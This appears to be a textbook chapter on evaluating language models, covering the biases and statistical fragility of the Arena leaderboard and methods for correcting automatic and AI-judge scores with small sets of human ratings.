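The best-known live leaderboard, Arena, began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. By May 2025, the site had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models (LMArena, 2025).

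### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates strength from the results of paired contests and is also common in sport. Each AI model i has a score s_i, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_i − s_j)/400))

This is the S-shaped curve used earlier for order swaps, but in units where every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as one win and one loss, so a decisive vote is counted twice to give it the same weight as a tie.

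Two models' scores can be compared even if voters have never compared the models directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each lead is about 70 points, so A leads C by about 141 points and should beat it 69% of the time. This inference assumes that each model's strength is a single quantity that stays the same against every opponent.

The table converts leads into win rates. The last column shows how many decisive votes between the two models are needed for a lead of that size to be statistically significant.

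| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Head-to-head votes for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

Arena now shows each model's *rank spread* beside its position. The spread gives the best and worst positions that the models' confidence intervals allow. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

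### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Testing every pair of votes in a data set of 57,477 would mean fitting the Bradley–Terry model about 1.65 billion times, so they used an approximation.

The researchers first fit the statistical model to all the votes. For each vote, they then calculate how fast the gap between two chosen models' scores would change if that vote counted slightly less, and extrapolate to removing it. Surprising results have the most influence. If the statistical model gives the favourite a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score 19 times as much as a win does. The researchers use this approximation only to choose which votes to remove. They remove the votes with the largest combined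 effect, then refit the statistical model exactly to check whether the order has changed.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted C++ projects for a CV. Both had preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of GPT-4-0125-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led at first, but removing a model's losses raises its score.)

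| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Chatbot Arena's ranking is sensitive to the removal of votes mainly because the top models are so close. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 more votes to displace the leader after excluding every vote involving the second-placed model, and 63 after excluding the models in second to fifth place. They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged the answers and its 80 questions were designed to separate models. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, and larger gaps between them could also explain its robustness.

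### What the two votes do and do not imply

This test measures worst-case sensitivity rather than bias, because it removes votes chosen for their effect on the result. An official could also change the result of an election won by one vote by discarding two of the winner's ballots, even if the count had been fair. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 about the two answers, it predicted that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 version in both cases. The votes may well be unusual, but discarding only the unusual votes that hurt one model would itself create a bias.

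Removing votes at random has a much smaller effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes this way (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards and sports data they tested, the leader never changed.

Confidence intervals estimate how much the scores would vary if the site had collected a different sample of votes from the same population, which is closer to removing votes at random than to removing chosen ones. A lead can therefore be statistically significant and still depend on a small set of votes. On WebDev Arena, where people compare web applications, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals, but removing 160 chosen votes out of 10,501 ended its sole lead.

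The method can also miss influential votes that matter only in combination. Any reversal it finds is certain, but finding none doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

The test is relevant to bias because it shows how little it might take to change the result. Operators' decisions about which votes to keep affect far more than two votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 a filter for over-represented prompts removed around 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. Both rules are sensible, but when the leaders are this close, an equally sensible set of rules could put a different model first.

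### Publishing the best of several versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, also has commercial interests, having begun selling evaluation services to companies, including model developers, in September 2025.

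Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

A lucky error usually inflates the highest score, even if all the versions are equally good, just as it does when someone uses a noisy metric to pick the best of ten translations. The next table shows the expected inflation when a developer tests identical versions, assuming every version meets opponents of equal strength and no votes are ties.

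| Identical versions tested | Inflation, 1,000 votes each | Inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Suppose the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The highest measured score will then be about 34 points above the average version, with about 27.5 of those points due to true strength and about 7 due to luck.

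Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing twenty in their detailed account of the simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers chose this variation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

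The table supports the operators' position on the size of the bias. Ten versions would produce a gain of 100 points only if their measured scores had a standard deviation of about 65. Chance alone would cause that much variation only if each version had about 30 votes. With a realistic number of votes, most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. But even 11 points matters in a close comparison, since it is more than the lead in the first two rows of the earlier table.

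### Two names for one model

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1069 under one and 1052 under the other. Four other models ranked between the two. Then they submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the difference between the first two scores was statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since each interval extended about 20 points either way. But a developer exploits this noise by publishing only the higher score. The published confidence interval doesn't account for that selection, because it is calculated as if only the winning version had been tested. The 38-point difference between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so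 it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

The operators also argued that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, and that the selection bias fades as new users vote. New votes are free of the bias, so they dilute the inflation from the old votes but don't eliminate it. If the table's 14 points of inflation came from 3,000 votes and the site then added 3,000 new ones, about 7 points would remain. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias completely.

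Selection can also favour a version that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta's listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the publicly downloadable version to the site separately.

### Unequal sampling

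Arena doesn't show every model equally often. Singh and colleagues found that on some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. They estimated that proprietary models had received 61.4% of all the data and fully open-source models 8.8%. Open models' share rises to 38.6% if it includes models whose developers publish the weights but not everything else. LMArena objected to the 8.8% figure and put open models' share at 40.9%, which is close to Singh and colleagues' broader total.

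A model with fewer votes has a less precise score, but not necessarily a biased one. If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes perfectly, the choice of opponents would affect only precision. In practice, some models do unusually well against particular rivals. Suppose X and Y are equally strong overall, but A beats X 60% of the time and Y only 45% of the time. If four-fifths of A's contests are against X and the rest against Y, its win rate is 57%, but with an even split it is 52.5%. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to contests between models that are often paired, which moves the result towards the even split.

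Frequent testing also gives developers more data, because they receive the prompts that Arena sends to their models. Users often repeat one another's prompts. In a sample from Cohere, 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama-3.1-8B.

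| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The training helped considerably with Arena-style prompts but not with MMLU, which shows that a developer can improve on one kind of prompt without improving generally. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge had scored ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

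### Models that leave the site

Arena retires old models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the operators had listed only 47 as retired. This was true of 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. A retired model keeps its score, but the mix of prompts changes after it leaves. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

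Suppose an old model beats a third model, M, in 60% of votes while most prompts are in English, and then leaves the site. Later, a new model beats M in 70% of votes, when many prompts are in Russian. Bradley–Terry scores would put the new model 77 points ahead of the old one. But if M is bad at Russian and the old model is good at it, the old model might have beaten M in 80% of votes on the later prompts. It should then be 94 points ahead of the new model.

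Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. When one model was retired before the mixture of tasks changed, the other three ended up in a different order. Retirements can also leave groups of models with no contests linking them, so the groups cannot be compared from the votes.

### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every version tested, limiting private tests to perhaps three versions at a time, and retiring equal shares of open and proprietary models. Arena has adopted weaker measures. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. It also publishes a list of retired models.

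Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. But once testing of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it, and Arena will publish the score. Under the policy, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of such adjustments.

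According to the policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting may correct the bias from unequal pairings, but it can't correct for choosing the luckiest of several versions of a model, for prompts that changed after a model left the leaderboard, or for voters who differ from other users.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes collected by interrupting 10% of ordinary chats to show the user answers from two randomly chosen models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect to its regression. If the site assigns sides at random, the preference for the left adds mostly chance error. The company effect is more serious because it helps the developers whose models people already use most.

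### Adjusting the votes for style

The Arena's voters, like the AI judges in controlled experiments, tend to prefer longer answers. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced an adjustment for length and formatting, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here θ is a model's strength before conversion to Arena points. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ terms measure how much each difference affects the vote. Each z starts from the difference divided by the total:

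(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The program then normalises these values to make the coefficients comparable, and estimates the coefficients together with the strengths.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer wins an otherwise even contest about 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point lead in Arena score. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

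The adjustment left ChatGPT-4o in first place but moved several models below it. Models with overlapping confidence intervals could share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
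| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models tied for sixth place before the adjustment and ranked between fourth and eighteenth after it. The choice between the two rankings therefore matters most for models that the original votes could barely separate.

Arena later tested adjustments for emojis and tone. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the regression included emojis and tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

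### Whether style is part of quality

LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may really be better. This is also the main objection to AlpacaEval's length correction, although that correction estimates a separate length effect for each model. Arena's adjustment uses one coefficient for all models, so it deducts the same amount from two models' equally long answers even if one adds useful explanations and the other adds filler.

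Even a perfect estimate of the effect of style wouldn't settle whether to remove it. *From Lists to Emojis*, a 2025 paper, treats a preference for lists, bold text and emojis as a bias that models can exploit to rank higher. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that style and information are intertwined, and that users benefit from a model that is more fun to use.

Tone can be part of the task a user sets. In Arena's results, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the model to make fun of them. But if a user asks for a fact and prefers a wrong answer because it is cheerful, the vote is a worse guide to quality.

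The unadjusted ranking better predicts which answers Arena's visitors will choose, but a company that will set its own rules for length and format may prefer the adjusted one. Style's effect on votes can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena found that it was different for web search, so it made unadjusted scores the default on that leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, which doesn't affect the text but matters to the person waiting for it.

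### Whose preferences one ranking represents

When voters disagree, a small lead may depend on who votes. Suppose one group prefers model A in 70% of contests and another prefers model B in 70%. If the first group casts 52% of the votes, A wins 50.8% of contests overall and leads by about 6 Elo points. If the first group casts 48%, B leads by the same amount.

Arena's visitors are not a random sample of people who use AI. Singh and colleagues say they are disproportionately software developers. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The site offers separate rankings by language, subject and occupation, which help readers who know which group they resemble.

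Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that pairwise votes can hide how voters divide. In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. They also construct a second population of ten equal groups with more varied tastes. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same as in the first population, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f in both.

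In the first population, the top three models are the ones that 40% of users like least, but in the second, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so anyone who tries the top three will find their favourite. Collecting more votes of the usual kind cannot distinguish the two populations, because they differ in which preferences occur together in the same person.

To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called *local stability*. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for each model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. The list a, b, c fails in the first population because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the one-third allowed for a list of three. Their method builds a ranking in stages, each time looking for models that suit users whom the earlier choices served badly.

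A test of the idea used simulated users based on Arena votes, with 20 models and 20 categories of prompt. Each user's preferences resembled the ranking for one category, with some random variation. When the variation was small, the Bradley–Terry lists of the top four and top five models did not meet the condition. With moderate variation only the top five failed, and with large variation none did. The new method met the condition every time.

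This shows that the problem could occur on Arena, but not how often it does, because a real person may ask about both code and poetry. The method also needs several comparisons from each user, and the site must choose the pairs based on earlier answers, so operators couldn't apply it to old votes. It also uses a different criterion from the usual ranking. Even if most users prefer A to B by a small margin, a pluralistic leaderboard may place B higher because B serves people whom the other leading models do not.

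### Observation and experiment on a live site

Some biases can be seen only on a site with real users and competing developers. An experiment with a fixed set of answers would not have revealed that Meta was testing 27 versions, that the share of Russian prompts was growing, or that people favour the company whose model they have just been using. Researchers can also find biases in a large record of votes that they would not have thought to test for in an experiment.

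But it is often impossible to tell from the same record what causes a pattern, such as why long answers win more votes. An experiment can change one feature and hold the rest constant. Swapping the order of two answers, for example, changes only their position. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

Operators can also run experiments on the live site, as Singh and colleagues did when they entered one model under two names. The two entries are equally good, so any difference between their scores is an error. It would take many such pairs to show whether the confidence intervals are wide enough. Operators could also show the same answer with headings to some visitors and without them to others. That would measure how much headings affect the votes of people asking their own questions, although the operators would still have to decide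 whether to count the effect as quality.

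## Correcting automatic scores with a small set of human labels

An evaluator who can afford only a few hundred human ratings can still use a biased automatic metric. The metric scores every output, and people rate a random sample of them. The evaluator then calculates how much higher or lower the metric's scores are than the human ones on that sample, on average, and subtracts this difference from the metric's overall average. Suppose an AI judge gives a system an average of 80 points over 10,000 outputs, but on the 500 outputs people rated, its scores average 6 points higher than theirs. The corrected average is 80 − 6 = 74.

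Correcting the judge's scores with human labels removes its average error, whatever the cause. A regression that adjusts for style removes only the effects of features that someone thought to measure, such as length or headings.

### Control variates

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied the idea to summaries and answers to questions. It used *control variates*, a standard technique for making simulations more precise. The technique takes each noisy measurement and subtracts a related quantity whose average is known. Here the noisy measurement is a human rating, and the related quantity is the metric's score, which is free to compute for every output.

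With *n* human ratings and a well-chosen weight on the metric, the variance of the estimated average is

[σ_f² × (1 − ρ²) + σ_a²] / n

Here σ_f² is the variance between outputs, σ_a² is the variance among ratings of the same output, and ρ is the correlation between the metric's scores and the expected human scores. Wei and Jia also separated these two variances.

The metric reduces only the variance that comes from differences between outputs. It can't reduce the variance that comes from raters, because it can't predict that a particular rater will be harsh that day. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, Chaganty and colleagues found that these two variances were about equal. In that case, a metric with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of ratings needed by 12.5%, and even a perfect metric reduces it by only half.

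The metrics of 2018 reduced the number of human judgments needed by between 7% and 13%. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric has lower worst-case variance, so larger reductions require a better metric or more consistent ratings. They lowered the ratio of σ_a² to σ_f² from 1.00 to 0.36 by having people edit each summary and measuring how much they changed, instead of asking for a score from 1 to 3. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary and scoring about $0.15, so needing fewer judgments did not necessarily make the evaluation cheaper.

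### An estimator for two systems

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, a general method for combining a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a larger unlabelled one. It is essentially the same as Chaganty and colleagues' method when used to estimate an average score. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to estimate the difference between two translation systems.

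Both systems translate the same texts. People score both translations of L texts, and the metric scores both translations of those texts and of U others. The estimate is

estimated gap = λ × M_unrated + (H_rated − λ × M_rated)

- M_unrated is the metric's average score difference, A minus B, on the U texts that people did not rate.
- H_rated is the average human score difference on the L texts that they did rate.
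- M_rated is the metric's average score difference on those same L texts.
- λ is a weight that determines how much the metric counts. If λ is 0, only the human ratings count.

The first term is the metric's own estimate of the gap, and the bracket corrects it. Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see why the result is unbiased:

estimated gap = H_rated + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

If the rated texts are a random sample, the metric's average difference has the same expected value on the rated and unrated texts, however biased the metric is. The bracketed term is therefore zero on average, and so is any fixed multiple of it. The estimate then has the same expected value as H_rated, which is the average human score difference. This holds even if the metric and the human raters use different scales.

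Suppose human raters put A ahead by 0.4 points on 500 texts. A's lead on the metric is 3.0 points on those texts but only 2.0 on 9,500 others, which suggests that the rated texts happened to suit A. Weighting this difference by 0.57 gives an estimate of 0.4 + 0.57 × (2.0 − 3.0) = −0.17, which puts B slightly ahead. A's lead on the metric affects the estimate only through the difference between the two sets of texts.

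This argument depends on choosing the texts that people rate at random. If the organisers had people rate only short texts, and the metric favoured A more on short texts than on long ones, the bracket would no longer average zero.

### The best weight

A weight that is too large adds chance error from the metric. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of λ, with its minimum at

λ* = Cov(human difference, metric difference) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(metric difference)]

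Apart from the factor 1 + L/U, this is the slope of a regression line that predicts the human score difference on a text from the metric's. At that weight, the variance is lower than with human ratings alone by the fraction

U/(L + U) × ρ²

where ρ is now the correlation between the human and metric score differences across texts. Because the formula squares the correlation, a metric that tends to disagree with people can help as much as one that tends to agree, with a negative weight.

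With L = 500, U = 9,500 and a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 0.95 × 0.36, or about 34%. The 500 ratings of each system are then as informative as 760 would be without the metric. Scoring an unlimited number of further texts would raise the reduction only to 36%.

The next table shows the effect of the correlation. Its last column assumes that the human score difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across texts and that the true gap is 1 point.

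| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of rated texts | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 520 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 590 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 760 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 1,280 | 96% |

The weight matters most when the correlation is low. If human and metric differences have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.3, a weight of 1 increases the variance by 45%, while the best weight, 0.285, reduces it by 9%.

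### Tests on translation data

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, in which people scored 11 to 17 systems on more than 1,000 texts each. They treated the full set of human scores as the truth. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, they drew 20 to 200 texts as the rated sample and another 800 whose human scores they hid from the estimator.

The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA, an AI judge, were narrow when it was used alone, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with the human ratings brought that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

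The gains were modest. Gao and colleagues measure them with the *prediction-powered saving ratio*, the squared correlation between human and metric score differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. It approximates the share of human ratings that a metric saves when there are many more unrated texts than rated ones. The table shows the best metric for each of the 2022 and 2023 datasets. The last two columns show how much scoring the two systems on different texts instead of the same ones increases the variance.

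| Dataset | Best metric | Ratings saved | Extra variance, human ratings only | Extra variance, with a metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 15.5% | 128% | 111% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 13.5% | 181% | 167% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 128% | 102% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 16% | 11% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 18% | 12% |

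These savings correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.43, so the example with a correlation of 0.6 is optimistic for translation. BLEU saved at most 1.4% on the three datasets from 2022. On those datasets, having people rate both systems on the same texts reduced the variance far more than adding any metric did, and it requires no extra ratings.

### False positives in small samples

The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes a fixed weight, but in practice the evaluator has to calculate the weight from the rated texts. This introduces a bias that shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The usual significance test also underestimates the uncertainty in small samples, which is a more serious problem there than the bias.

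Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems and set a target false positive rate of 5%. With only 20 rated texts, the usual test declared a winner in 7% to 12% of trials. Much of the error came from estimating the weight and the variances from so few texts.

A *permutation test* kept the rate at about 5%. It randomly reverses the sign of the score difference on some texts, as if A and B had swapped places, and recalculates the estimate. After many repetitions, the evaluator counts how often chance alone produces a lead as large as the observed one. This test detects real differences slightly less often than the usual test, but an evaluator with a few dozen ratings should prefer it because avoiding a false winner is the priority in a close comparison.

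### Choosing a metric by what it saves

A metric can rank systems well and still save few human ratings. On the English–German data, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT has used to measure agreement on pairs of systems, but it ranked tenth by saving ratio, at 9.1%. MetricX-XL ranked first by saving ratio and sixth by soft pairwise accuracy.

The two measures suit different uses. Soft pairwise accuracy is relevant when the metric will be used alone, because it penalises bias that reverses verdicts. When human ratings will be used to correct the metric, a constant bias in favour of one system is harmless, but the metric's scores need to show on which texts that system does better or worse than usual.

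The saving ratio also separates metrics more clearly. On the Japanese–English data, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly in saving ratio, compared with 338 in soft pairwise accuracy. To check that the ratio predicts real savings, Gao and colleagues counted how many ratings each metric saved in reaching an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Across metrics, the correlation between these savings and the ratio ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

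*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies a similar ratio to AI judges that compare language models, and finds that it predicts the actual reduction in variance almost perfectly. Training can also make a judge more useful. After fine-tuning, the small model Skywork-8B saved more human ratings than GPT-4 did.

### What happens when the systems are close

The correlation depends on how much the two systems' outputs differ from text to text. A small quality gap does not by itself lower the correlation, which is unaffected by the systems' average scores. Adding two points to all of A's scores, for example, would change the gap but not the correlation.

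Let r be the correlation between the metric's score difference and the true difference in quality on each text. Let σ_D be the standard deviation of that true difference across texts, and σ_N the standard deviation of the rating noise in the human score difference. If the noise is unrelated to the metric, the squared correlation is

ρ² = r² × σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_N²)

Suppose r is 0.8 and σ_N is 20 points. If A is good at news and B is good at speech, σ_D might also be 20 points, and the metric would save up to 32% of the ratings. If A and B are successive versions of one model and translate most texts almost identically, σ_D might be 5 points, and the saving would fall below 4%. The average gap between A and B could be the same in both cases. The metric may also be worse at detecting subtle differences, which would also lower r.

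Gao and colleagues' data give some support for this concern. On English–German, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was 0.33 for single systems but only 0.23 for differences between systems. Metrics can often identify texts that are hard for every system, but the effect of that shared difficulty cancels when one system's score is subtracted from another's. The published ratios average over close and distant pairs, so they do not show how much smaller a metric's savings are for the closest pairs.

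However, even a small percentage saving can mean many fewer ratings when the systems are close. A 10% saving is 10 ratings on a pair that needs 100, and 1,000 on a pair that needs 10,000. Showing raters both outputs side by side may also increase the saving, since Song and colleagues observed that raters then mark more consistently, which should reduce σ_N.

### Correcting for a judge's error rates

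Another approach is to measure how often a judge makes each kind of mistake and use those error rates to correct the score calculated from its verdicts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for an AI judge that marks answers right or wrong.

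Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability q₁ (its *sensitivity*) and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀ (its *specificity*). The share of answers it accepts is

p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 69% of a system's answers, the system's corrected accuracy is 0.49/0.70, or 70%. The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected figure with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates.

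The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies the sampling error in p, fivefold when J is 0.2. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into the estimation, and can let them vary between kinds of output.

*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to side-by-side comparisons, where the outcome is a win, a draw or a loss. A three-by-three table contains the probability of each metric verdict given each human verdict. Multiplying the true rates of wins, draws and losses by this table gives the metric's rates. The paper's Bayesian model estimates the table and the true rates together, so uncertainty about the metric's errors widens the final interval.

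Without the correction, the metrics agreed with the human evaluation for about half of the pairs of systems. In about 30% of pairs, they showed a significant difference where the human evaluation showed none, and in 10% to 20% they scored the system that people had rated lower significantly higher. With the correction, Deriu and colleagues matched the result of the human evaluation 95% of the time, using about half the usual number of human ratings.

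This is a much larger saving than Gao and colleagues found, but part of it probably comes from how Deriu and colleagues collected the ratings. They gathered them in batches and stopped rating a pair once the result was clear. Even without a metric, this reduces the number of ratings spent on lopsided pairs, so the remaining ratings go to the close ones.

### When error rates differ between systems

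Estimating a judge's error rates separately for every system requires human labels for every system. Evaluators can instead measure the rates once and reuse them if the probability of a mistake depends only on whether an answer is correct, but not if the judge is, for example, more likely to accept correct answers written in one system's style.

Suppose A answers 72% of questions correctly and B answers 70%. The judge's specificity is 0.8 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B. The table shows what happens if the evaluator measures these rates on A's answers and applies them to both systems.

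| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72.0% | 70.0% | +2.0 |
| Judge's raw figure | 70.4% | 72.5% | −2.1 |
| Corrected with A's rates | 72.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 72.0% | 70.0% | +2.0 |

The shared correction makes the comparison worse, because dividing by J magnifies the part of the bias that comes from the difference in rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such differences when two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. One comparison corrected with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong ranking. On mathematics, the judges' error rates were more alike for the two models. The models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points there, but Mistral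 Large's raw verdicts still put the better model 4.6 points behind.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing any rates between them. Sharing is indefensible if J clearly differs between systems, and may be unsafe even if the difference could be zero. The risk is greatest when systems are nearly tied, because even a small remaining bias can reverse their ranking.

Once an evaluator has collected human labels for both systems, however, prediction-powered inference can use those labels without assuming anything about error rates. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals kept close to 95% coverage as the judge got worse and as the difference between the error rates grew. Error-rate correction is therefore most attractive when an evaluator can't collect new labels and has good evidence that earlier estimates of the error rates still apply. Deriu and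 colleagues avoid much of the problem by estimating their table from human ratings of the same two systems they compare.

### The limit for judges no better than the system

Correction is most needed when the systems under test are better than the judge. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. System A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets those 80 right and 10 more. The judge disagrees with each system only on the extra questions and marks those correct answers wrong, so it scores A at 95% and B at 90%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 90%.

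*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels an automatic judge can save when evaluators correct its scores. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the system being evaluated answers correctly, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

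The proof first shows that, for right-or-wrong scores, the judge can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. It then shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the system, so each label is worth at most two.

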